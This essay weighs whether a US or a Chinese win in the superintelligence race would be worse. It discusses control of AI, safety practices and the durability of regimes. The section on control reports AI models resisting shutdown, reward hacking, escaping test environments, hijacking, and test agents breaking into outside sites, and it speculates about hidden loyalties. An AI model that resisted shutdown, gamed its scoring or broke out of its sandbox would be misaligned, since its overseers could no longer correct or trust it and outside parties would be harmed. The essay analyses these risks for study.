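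Evidence about intentions is easier to find, because China and the United States already have far weaker neighbors. China has settled most of its land borders by compromise, often taking the smaller share, and accepted about 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometers it had claimed from Tajikistan. It also pressed Mongolia with new border fees after the Dalai Lama visited in 2016. The United States invaded the Dominican Republic in 1965, Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989. Great powers' treatment of weak neighbors would be a fairer reference class than China's whole history, though still an imperfect one, because Russia's influence in Central Asia and Mongolia limits what China can do there.

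Promises of restraint are easy to make, so a concession that goes against a state's own interests would be better evidence. China could accept the 2016 ruling and withdraw from reefs that the tribunal found to be in Philippine waters. The United States could submit its own disputes to an international court and obey a ruling against it.

People who disagree about Beijing's aims would also need a test that separates their views. They could agree to watch how China uses its growing power over states it doesn't claim, particularly whether it starts to choose their leaders or rewrite their laws. An invasion of Taiwan wouldn't settle the disagreement, because someone who thinks Beijing wants only what it considers its own territory would expect it as much as someone who thinks Beijing wants to rule other countries.

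## Whether the winner would control the AI it builds

A state can use superintelligence to dominate others only if the superintelligence obeys it. If a Chinese company lost control of its AI, the Chinese government could not use that AI to rule everyone else.

When a country chooses between racing and holding back, the fear of escape counts towards the risk of catastrophe, and the fear of an obedient AI in Chinese hands lowers v, the value of a safe win by the rival. Let a be the chance that an American winner loses control of its AI, and b the chance that a Chinese winner does. An American win is then worth 1 − a and a Chinese win is worth (1 − b)v. The difference is

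(b − a) + (1 − b)(1 − v)

The first term is the extra risk of escape. The second is the loss from an obedient AI in Chinese hands, which counts only if the AI hasn't escaped. With Anna's v of 0.53 and niplav's average risks in a race (10% for an American project and 20% for a Chinese one), the sum is 0.10 + 0.38. Nearly four fifths of the loss she fears therefore comes from an obedient AI.

People often don't know whether they fear AI takeover or Chinese values more. In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter describes the same people naming the risk of AI takeover as their main concern in some company and Chinese values in other company. Another commenter guesses that two fifths of the harm from a Chinese win comes from a higher risk of takeover and three fifths from a worse future if there is no takeover. For someone with Anna's v who puts the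 American risk at 10%, that split implies a Chinese risk of about 31%. To support it, the evidence would have to show that a Chinese winner is about three times as likely as an American one to lose control of its AI.

### Safety practices in the two countries

The closest thing to a common measure is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked seven experts, including one who runs a safety institute in Beijing, to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The "existential safety" category covers a company's plans for keeping very advanced AI under control and its research on the subject.

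| Company | Country | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | F |
| xAI | United States | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F |

On the underlying scale, which runs from 0 to 4.3, the American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74. But Anthropic and xAI are two points apart, about twice the gap between the national averages. On this evidence, a win by xAI would be no safer than a win by Z.ai, yet people who want the United States to win rarely say which company they have in mind.

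Much of the index measures what companies publish and promise, such as a written safety framework, a public whistleblowing policy or a signature on a voluntary code. None of the three Chinese companies has published a framework, and the reviewers attribute these companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation. The reviewers call the companies' deference to the government "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. American companies have the documents, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

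Chinese companies also publish few safety test results. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories published any safety evaluation, and that none disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine Chinese companies and found published results for 31 of them. Only nine had results by the day of launch.

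The 3.6% figure probably overstates the gap. SemiAnalysis did not credit a flagship model's results to its smaller versions, as Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains, and the firm warned that a missing result doesn't prove a missing test. It also gave no comparable count for American companies, which publish safety reports for some of their major models. More importantly, it found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model together with public tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

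In September 2026 a Chinese national standards committee, supervised by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued a new version of its AI safety framework. Arab48 reports that the framework warns that models may acquire permissions or outside resources without authorization, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. But according to SemiAnalysis, it imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities. China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. American companies largely regulate themselves, so neither government requires a company to show that it can control its strongest model.

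Chinese researchers discuss the problem too. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* cited a May 2024 report by Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that tracks Chinese safety work, as evidence that the discussion there sometimes extends to human extinction. Another commenter suspected that most Chinese safety research dealt with factual errors and politically awkward answers. That was a fair worry in early 2025, when they wrote, but Chinese groups have since begun testing domestic models for the behavior that concerns people who fear a loss of control.

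### What refusals show

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by the American standards agency NIST, is a widely quoted comparison of American and Chinese models. In its tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (wording that gets around a model's training), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted.

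A refusal test measures protection against misuse, which isn't the same as alignment. A model that explains how to write a computer virus is doing what its user asked, though it is disobeying its maker if the maker trained it to refuse. So a high compliance rate is modest evidence that a company can't yet instill the behavior it wants, or hasn't tried very hard. It is almost no evidence about whether a superintelligence would obey the Chinese government, which could have the refusals removed whenever they got in its way. A model that refused every harmful request could still be pursuing some aim of its own.

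Agent hijacking is somewhat closer to the question, because a hijacked agent stops working for its operator. But it does so because it has mistaken an attacker's text for a genuine instruction, not because it has acquired a goal that nobody gave it.

The gap in these tests can close fairly quickly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported that none of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against the Chinese model. GLM-5.2 also refused most malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten technical tasks that involved building working exploits, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which CAISI tested with its British counterpart the same month, also helped to build exploits.

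For its GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but it tested the American models with the filters their companies add for public use. The results are a fair guide for a hospital deciding which model to install, but a poorer guide to how well each company trains its models, because a filter can block an answer the underlying model would have given. CAISI also belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. When it released the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary announced that American AI "dominates".

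### Models that act against instructions

The better evidence about control comes from tests in which nobody is trying to misuse the model. One common failure is reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing the task. In 2016, an OpenAI agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly, because this earned more points than finishing the race.

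The safety company Gray Swan measured reward hacking in models from both countries, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's best models 4.1%. Models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, as were those of the American chipmaker Nvidia. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. As in the safety index, OpenAI and Anthropic did much better than the Chinese companies, but some other American companies did not.

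Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on a DeepSeek model released in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier DeepSeek systems in several tests, including those for blackmail. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time. The rate fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The difference suggests that the model prioritizes finishing its job over staying under control unless told otherwise, a serious weakness in a system that works alone for days.

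American agents have done worse outside the laboratory. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR, a testing organization, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The Anadolu Agency reported the same month that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. Meta has reported a similar incident, and Australia's government said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health portals.

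Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks to see what the agents were capable of. The agents had internet access, and the developers' filters were off. Some agents took what UK AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations.

The Chinese model Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment that the British institute had developed, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*. But nobody has reported a Chinese agent attacking outsiders on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in.

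That absence is weak evidence that Chinese companies have better control. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, asks whether a Chinese laboratory would tell the public about such an incident. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to anyone else. American federal law doesn't guarantee disclosure either, yet OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents. Z.ai used to keep a public list of the software flaws its model had found, then took it down and said it would publish through state databases. In Chinese technical papers, Colville found reports of agents exploiting loose network settings and crashing internal systems, but none of agents breaking out of a properly secured environment.

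Differences in openness distort the comparison between American and Chinese companies in both directions. American companies publish more, so they get better grades in the safety index but have a longer list of known accidents. Their agents are also more capable, so they can do more damage when they misbehave. A Chinese company that took the lead would have agents at least as capable, and it is hard to tell from its record so far how it would handle them.

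### The argument from the Party's fear

Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a reason to expect Beijing to control AI better. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier whom Shih considers responsible for AI, had said at Davos that China shouldn't go all out on AI without knowing where the brakes are. Shih thinks the Party means this because it fears that someone, abroad or in its own ranks, will use AI to take its power, and it wants a way to stop everything. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek's headquarters has people who can shut things down, because every major Chinese internet company does. He expects the Party to place such people in every agency and business that uses advanced AI.

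A superintelligence that escaped would threaten the Party's power more than any dissident could. So the more someone believes that the Party cares only about keeping power, the more they should expect it to stop a dangerous AI, which would protect everyone. China's likely behavior also has to be compared with the American record. The person who opened the LessWrong discussion couldn't say that the United States was likelier than China to "hit the big red button".

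When Patel asked what would make the Party shut an AI down, Shih's example was a model that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. But censors watch for forbidden content, and an AI could secretly copy itself to other computers or sabotage the training of its successor without producing any. Shih also says the Party will invest heavily in AI, and Patel pointed out that officials reacted enthusiastically to DeepSeek's success.

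Stopping a dangerous AI project also depends on someone reporting the problem. In 2003 Chinese officials hid the spread of SARS until a military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than the health ministry admitted. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the illness later named Covid-19. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory who saw signs of deception in a new model would have to tell a manager whose career depended on the model, and couldn't safely go to the newspapers. Yet once the truth about SARS came out, the leadership dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing within weeks and quarantined thousands of people.

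To stop a dangerous AI, someone has to notice the danger and report it, and someone with the power to act has to be willing to do so. Suppose the chance of noticing is 50% in both China and the United States. If a Chinese engineer's warning gets through 30% of the time and the government then acts 90% of the time, the chance of stopping the AI is 13.5%. The chance is the same if an American engineer's warning gets through 90% of the time and leads to action 30% of the time. Shih's argument is about the willingness to act, and the objection about hidden bad news is about whether warnings get through, so both can be right.

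The United States may be more likely to act than critics think. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. So Washington can stop a leading model when it wants to. But it acted because people might use the model to threaten the state, which was also the Party's reason in Shih's example. No government has yet stopped a model because the model itself was out of control. In the Hugging Face case, nobody at OpenAI could have acted during the attack because the company hadn't noticed it.

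### How hard the problem is

Some people think that whether a superintelligence escapes human control hardly depends on who builds it. One participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* writes that if alignment isn't possible, it doesn't matter which country builds the AI that kills everyone. The builder also wouldn't matter if alignment turned out to be easy, since even a careless company would then succeed at it.

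The table below illustrates this using the formula from the start of this section. The risks are made up, and v is 0.53 throughout.

| Difficulty of alignment | Risk of escape, American winner | Risk of escape, Chinese winner | Loss from extra risk | Loss from an obedient AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Middling | 30% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Very hard | 90% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

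How much more careful one country is than the other matters a great deal only in the middle row. In the last row, there is almost no reason left to prefer an American win. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard therefore can't consistently say that losing to China would be much worse than winning, and should care far more about whether anyone builds superintelligence at all than about who wins.

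A participant in the LessWrong discussion breaks the case for the middle row into three claims: people can build a superintelligence they control, doing so takes substantial extra time or money, and American laboratories are much more likely to spend it. The evidence on safety practices supports the last claim for OpenAI and Anthropic, at least for now. The participant thinks the first claim is probably false. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is slightly more hopeful. He thinks that spending about 5% more on safety than commercial interest requires might give a company roughly an even chance of avoiding takeover.

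Some of the risk that people attribute to China comes from the race being close. If China won, it would most likely be by a narrow margin, and any winner with a lead of a few weeks has little time to spend on safety. One commenter wants the United States far ahead mainly so that it could use some of its lead to work on safety without needing China to cooperate. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese lead, since in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors a longer lead makes any team more careful. A large Chinese lead might be safer than a narrow American one, though such a lead is unlikely while American companies have so many more chips.

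### Whose aims an obedient AI would serve

If the AI does obey, it still matters whom it obeys. Current models give some evidence, because companies already train political views into or out of them. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In tests NIST published, DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. A study described by Geopolitical Monitor found that DeepSeek's R1 refused to answer questions about Taiwan and, when asked whether China was a democracy, called the country a "whole-process people's democracy".

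The censorship is less consistent than the law suggests. CAISI asked several models politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured how often the answers matched Party talking points. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking gave matching answers to about 26% of the questions in Chinese, level with the most censored model CAISI had tested, but to only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Moonshot may not care what the model tells Spanish speakers, since the law protects the Party from Chinese citizens. Or the training may not have carried over from one language to another, which would suggest that the Party, like anyone else, could struggle to give an AI lasting loyalties.

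American models have political leanings too, though no law dictates them. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared language models' answers to American opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans, and found that models fine-tuned with human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people. A company's owner can influence a model more directly. In July 2025 users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's posts before it answered contentious questions, and xAI changed the model's instructions after the story spread.

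This evidence suggests that an obedient Chinese AI would serve the Party, while an obedient American one would serve whoever ran the company that built it, unless the government took charge. The difference matters to people in other countries. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company publicly refusing the People's Liberation Army. But a company that can refuse its government can also ignore the public, and a government facing superintelligence might not accept a refusal.

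Political bias in a chatbot shows what its owners want the public to hear. This is evidence about their motives, but it doesn't reveal what they would do with power over other countries.

### Evidence that could come in time

Companies release new models every few months, so some evidence about control will arrive before governments have to decide. If cheating and resistance to shutdown become rarer as models grow more capable, the estimates of both a and b should fall. But a model too weak to overpower anyone can't show how a stronger one would behave. Tests are also getting less reliable. Fangcun's researchers noticed that the DeepSeek model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns in a report that ordinary evaluations may miss ways in which Chinese models behave differently. That warning applies to any model, Chinese or not,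 that can tell a test from real use.

China's record of managing dangerous technology is mixed. Its airlines had no fatal crash between August 2010 and March 2022, and it has had no serious accident at its more than 50 nuclear reactors. But the SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004, and after a high-speed train crash near Wenzhou killed 40 people in 2011, workers buried part of the wreckage at the scene. People can therefore find examples to support either view of whether a Chinese company would be reckless. Aviation is a poor match for AI, because engineers learned to make planes safe by studying thousands of crashes, and an AI that escaped might kill everyone before anyone could learn from the failure.

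A decision that costs money would be better evidence than a safety framework or a published score. If Beijing took a popular model off the market because it had deceived its testers, with no forbidden political content involved, that would support Shih's argument far better than another speech about brakes. The American equivalent would be a company that stopped training its best model for the same reason while its competitors continued.

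People who disagree about how careful China is could agree on such a test now. Those who accept Shih's argument should expect the authorities to step in visibly within months of a serious incident with a Chinese agent, while those who think officials hide bad news should expect the outside world to hear of the incident first from a foreign victim. They would also need to agree on how to compare the models themselves, using the same tasks and the same filters, switched on for both sides or off for both. Outsiders can already run such tests without permission on Chinese models that anyone can download. Testing the strongest American models without their filters requires the companies' consent, which CAISI and the British institute have had but most independent researchers have not.

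## Whether the winning regime would loosen its rule or entrench it

An obedient superintelligence would do what the winning country's government wanted, so much depends on who would run that government decades later. People who fear a Chinese win usually predict that the Communist Party would use AI to stay in power permanently. But that prediction can't be tested until someone specifies an event and a date.

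*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) catalogues the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Its criteria for when a regime begins and ends define the event to be predicted. Under its criteria, an autocracy ends if someone other than the incumbent or an ally wins a competitive election and takes office. A democracy becomes an autocracy if an elected government changes the rules, or arrests its opponents, to limit competition in later elections.

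The prediction about China could then be that no opponent of the Communist Party will win a national election and take office within 30 years of a Chinese AI victory. The matching prediction for the United States is that within 30 years of an American victory, the government will have stopped its opponents from competing fairly. The 30-year limit is arbitrary, but any limit is better than none. A regime can also loosen its rule in smaller ways, such as by obeying its courts. The other extreme is lock-in, entrenchment so complete that institutions or values stay fixed for a very long time.

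### How autocracies have ended

Autocratic regimes usually outlast their leaders. In the data that Geddes and her co-authors collected, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. In Iran, for instance, clerics took over after the shah fell in 1979. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes therefore brought democracy.

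After a regime fell, democracy followed nearly three times in four if insiders had changed the rules or the regime had lost an election, but less than one time in five if a coup, an uprising, an invasion or an insurgency had forced it out. These are simple comparisons, as Geddes and colleagues warn, and the conditions that allow a peaceful exit may also favor democracy.

Rulers also have good reasons to keep power. Among leaders of one-man dictatorships, 69% suffered exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37% in regimes run by a dominant party.

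China is formally a party regime, and since 1990 about two thirds of the party regimes that broke down have become democracies. But Xi Jinping removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has more personal power than any Chinese leader since Mao. If China now counts as a one-man dictatorship, a transition to democracy is less likely, because more than 80% of such dictatorships end by force.

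The table gives rough forecasts for the next 50 years, calculated from these figures by assuming that regimes of each kind fall at a steady rate. The second row is instead calculated by assuming that a 77-year-old regime has an even chance of lasting another 77 years.

| China treated as | Chance that the regime ends within 50 years | Share followed by democracy | Chance that democracy comes next |
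|---|---|---|---|
| A typical autocracy (median life 14 years) | 92% | Under a half | Under 46% |
| A party regime that has lasted 77 years | 39% | Two thirds | 26% |
| A one-man dictatorship (median life 8 years) | 99% | About a half | About 49% |
| A monarchy (2% end each year) | 64% | One in eight | 8% |

The forecasts run from 8% to nearly 50%, and a person could choose any of them in good faith. The two-thirds figure is probably too high for a future case. Haggard and Kaufman's *Democratization During the Third Wave* (2016) says that some military and one-party dictatorships had used the Cold War rivalry to win support from the great powers, and that the end of the rivalry helped to bring them down. The end of the Cold War was a one-time event, and a China that had just won the AI race wouldn't be relying on a foreign patron that could withdraw its support.

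### Police and soldiers who can refuse

Rulers have always needed others to watch, arrest and shoot people for them. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove this need, which is the main reason to think AI would make a regime last longer.

A regime that relies on human enforcers must employ a lot of them. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch 16 million, or one for every 180. At that ratio China would need nearly eight million. A regime with an AI that could read every message and track every face would need far fewer. Anthropic says that security agencies in Xinjiang already use facial recognition and biometric data for repression on a scale that people alone couldn't manage.

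Enforcers can also refuse orders. In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power from Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If a crackdown needs ten commanders and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is about 35%. If the ten were copies of one AI model, they would probably all obey or all refuse, and a government would have tested them beforehand.

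Refusal doesn't always stop a crackdown, though. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Party imprisoned him and found enough willing soldiers in other units. The more likely it is that the Chinese government could do the same today without AI, the less we should expect AI to add to its staying power.

The regime would also still depend on the loyalty of the people who give the machines their orders, train the next model and keep the data centers running. There might be a few hundred of them instead of millions, but any of them could turn against the leader. So the argument is a strong reason to expect fewer successful uprisings, but a much weaker reason to expect an end to palace coups.

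### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence about what AI has already done for an autocracy comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues' *AI-tocracy* (2023). They counted 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, using a database built from news reports. They also found 28,023 contracts, out of nearly three million government contracts, that public security agencies had awarded to companies making facial-recognition AI.

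Local governments bought more of this AI after unrest. A prefecture (a large administrative district) with one standard deviation more unrest bought 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter. The researchers couldn't tell whether the AI reduced later protests simply by comparing places with and without it, because places with more unrest bought more of it.

They used the weather instead, because protest depends partly on conditions such as thunder and rain, which no government controls. When the weather favored protest, places with little AI had more protests. An increase of one standard deviation in AI cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by half or more. Cameras alone had no noticeable effect, and neither did AI bought by other departments, such as hospitals and schools. That makes it less likely that the weather mattered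 less in places with more AI simply because they were better run.

A year after buying the AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is the most direct evidence that AI can replace some enforcers.

The estimated reduction of a quarter is uncertain. In two of the four versions of the calculation, it narrowly misses the 5% threshold for statistical significance, though it passes the 10% one. The unrest data also come from news reports, which censorship could distort. Beraja and colleagues argue that censors mostly leave local unrest alone, and they found similar results for more and less politically sensitive kinds of unrest.

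Fewer protests may not mean a longer-lived regime. Most of these protests were small, and a government can survive thousands of them. The researchers say that China's stability doesn't yet rest mainly on AI. The Soviet Union liberalized because its leader wanted to, and street surveillance would not have prevented that.

The study also found that repression funded invention in China's facial-recognition industry. Two years after winning its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half, and many of them were for ordinary commercial customers. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting. These results count against the old hope that autocracies will loosen because repression stifles invention and leaves them behind. The effect may not hold in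 other industries, since a surveillance industry is the most likely place to find it.

Using facial recognition in the 2010s didn't require a lead over the United States, which fits Amodei's point that a government can repress its own people without winning the race. Winning would still matter if it ended foreign pressure on that government.

### Succession and lock-in

In extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (Econlib, 2005), the economist Bryan Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler lost a war, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin's death, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao's. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be brief or merely unlucky, and suggests that later totalitarians might learn from their mistakes.

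Caplan argues that a lasting regime needs successors who still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders see them, or it will fall dangerously behind. Gorbachev, for example, travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s and later wrote that the trips had shaken his faith in the Soviet system. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are technology that solves the problem of succession and political movement towards a world government. A regime that won the AI race decisively might get both.

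North Korea is an awkward case for this argument. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, and Kim Jong Un did not become a reformer despite going to school in Switzerland. But the country is also extremely poor, as the argument predicts for a state that shuts itself off.

AI might help with succession more directly. A government could build its aims into the AI that ran its police, army and ministries, and make the AI reject any change to them. Unlike human successors, the AI wouldn't age or pick up new ideas while studying abroad, and it wouldn't obey a later leader who tried to reform the system as Gorbachev did. A founder might hesitate to do this, because he too would be unable to change the aims, and instructions written in 2030 would eventually have to be applied to situations that nobody had imagined. If he kept a way of changing them, rivals would try to capture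 it.

Lock-in would require far more stability than any modern autocracy has had. Monarchies are among the most durable autocracies in the postwar data, and about 2% of them fall each year, which gives them an even chance of lasting 34 years. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.07%, nearly 30 times lower. In the earlier calculation about Russell and Hook, extinction was preferable only if a tyranny lasted more than about 640 years. A regime with a 2% yearly risk of falling has about a two-in-a-million chance of lasting that long.

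Someone who expects lock-in therefore has to explain which causes of collapse AI would remove. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime that wanted to lock in its rule would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. No totalitarian state has come close to doing all of this. In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan still thought a world totalitarian order was "probably more likely than most people think".

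### The forecast that trade would liberalize China

Around 2000, American leaders confidently predicted that China's government would loosen its rule. In March 2000, President Clinton, arguing for China's entry into the World Trade Organization, said that trying to control the internet was like trying "to nail Jell-O to the wall". George W. Bush, then a presidential candidate, said that time was on America's side if it traded freely with China. China joined the organization in December 2001.

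In 1996 the economist Henry Rowen predicted that China would become a democracy around 2015, because other Asian countries had done so as they became richer. In 2007 he revised this and expected Freedom House, an American organization that grades countries on their liberties, to rate China partly free by 2015 and free by 2025. In its 2025 report Freedom House rated China not free, giving it nine points out of 100.

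The economic half of the forecast came true. China's income per person is about twelve times what it was in 2001 and, after inflation, is now higher than South Korea's was when it held a free presidential election in 1987. But the Chinese government learned to filter the internet, detained hundreds of lawyers and activists in 2015, and held perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps from 2017. In its 2017 national security strategy, the Trump administration said that decades of policy had rested on the mistaken belief that China's integration would liberalize it.

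Defenders of the policy have some fair replies. Clinton also said that WTO membership wouldn't guarantee political reform, only that it would force China to face the choice sooner. Chinese people gained freedoms that the forecast depended on, such as choosing their jobs and travelling abroad. And China might have been even more repressive if the United States had kept it poor and isolated. This last reply is reasonable, but nobody can observe that alternative, so it also makes the forecast impossible to test. The forecasts that gave a date, as Rowen's did, were wrong.

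Rowen relied on the pattern that rich countries tend to be democracies, but this may be because wealth keeps democracies from collapsing, not because it turns dictatorships into democracies. Suppose that a tenth of all dictatorships, rich or poor, become democracies every decade, and that a fifth of poor democracies collapse every decade while rich ones never do. Eventually nearly all rich countries will be democracies, but only a third of poor ones will be. Adam Przeworski and his colleagues, whose work Geddes and her co-authors discuss, also found that an economic crisis doesn't make a dictatorship more likely to give way to democracy. If neither growth nor crisis reliably leads to democracy, the extra wealth that AI would bring to a Chinese winner is a poor reason to expect liberalization.

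In 1979 Kirkpatrick saw no grounds for expecting Communist regimes to transform themselves, but the Soviet regime did so within about a decade. Twenty years after her forecast, Americans expected China to change in the same way, and it didn't. These failures are a reason to distrust confident forecasts in general.

### Would a secure regime relax?

According to the hopeful argument mentioned earlier, a Party that nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from its critics and might let them speak. Small drones could disarm anyone who tried violence, so the police would have less reason to punish opinions.

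Russia under Vladimir Putin gives some support to the idea that a regime represses less harshly when it is secure. In the 2000s, when he was popular and the economy was growing, the government relied mostly on manipulating the news and harassing independent broadcasters. Later, as its control of opinion slipped, it turned to long prison sentences and a near-total ban on protest.

Regimes have rarely relaxed because they felt secure. Stalin had never been safer than after the victory of 1945, yet he sent many returning prisoners of war to labor camps and began new purges. The thaw came after his death. Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, when no organized opposition threatened the Party. Both leaders feared their own colleagues, who may be able to replace a leader even when the public cannot overthrow the government. The argument that a secure regime would loosen its rule therefore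 requires AI to protect the leader from his colleagues too. AI might do so, but he would then also be free to do whatever he liked.

Xi's China also suggests that a regime doesn't loosen its rule just because it grows stronger. The country was richer and stronger in 2017 than ever before, yet it built the camps in Xinjiang. Someone who expects a victorious Party to loosen its rule could reply that the Party didn't feel secure, and that only an unbeatable AI would make it feel so. Nobody can rule this out, because no party has ever had such an AI.

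Even if the hopeful view is right, it doesn't imply that the regime would liberalize. A regime that tolerates criticism because criticism can't change anything has given up no power. In the earlier calculation, this tolerance would raise the value of the entrenched outcome but not the probability of the liberalizing one. If Anna raised the value of the entrenched outcome from 0.6 to 0.8, her v would rise from 0.53 to 0.63, still below the break-even point of 0.71. To change her mind about racing, she would need either to change her forecast or to stop minding that nobody could vote the government out.

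### The same question for the United States

Recent events have made it less certain that American democracy would survive victory in the AI race, though Americans who compare a Chinese win with an American one often assume it would. Donald Trump tried to overturn his election defeat before leaving office in January 2021. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. After returning to power in 2025, Trump pardoned or freed about 1,500 people prosecuted over the attack on the Capitol.

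Democracy ratings have fallen too. Freedom House gave the United States 94 points in its 2010 report and 84 in its 2025 report, which covered the year before Trump's return. Bright Line Watch asks American political scientists to score the country's democracy from 0 to 100, and their average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025. Political scientists lean left, which may exaggerate this drop. The United States still rates far above China, which Freedom House gives 9 points.

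The United States also has history in its favor, since no democracy nearly as rich has ever become a dictatorship. Under the rules that Geddes and her co-authors use, it would count as a dictatorship only if it limited competition in its elections.

The argument about enforcers applies to Americans as well. A president who wanted to stay after losing an election would need soldiers, police and officials to go along, and they swear their oaths to the Constitution. AI systems that replaced them would follow whoever controlled them, unless someone had built them to refuse unlawful orders. An American leader might have an easier time than a Chinese one in one respect, because American safeguards depend heavily on people's willingness to refuse orders, whereas the Party has long watched its own armed forces for disloyalty.

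A company that built the strongest AI could also seize power by giving it a hidden loyalty to the company's owner, which the officials who bought it might not be able to detect. China's leaders have more power over their companies, so this kind of coup is probably less likely there. Noahpinion's *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century* raises the broader worry that digital technology has been creating order in autocracies and chaos in democracies, but says it is far too early to know whether this will last.

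The risk of an American power grab has to be large to change a decision by itself. Suppose an entrenched American regime would be worth 0.6, the same as Anna's entrenched Chinese one. If she adopted niplav's 35% chance that the people in charge of American AI take power for themselves, an American win would be worth 0.86 and a Chinese win 0.53, or 0.62 times as much. She would still race. The chance of an American power grab would have to reach about 63% before holding back looked better. That threshold would be lower for someone who thought a takeover by a single American billionaire would be worse than Party rule.

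### No past regime had this technology

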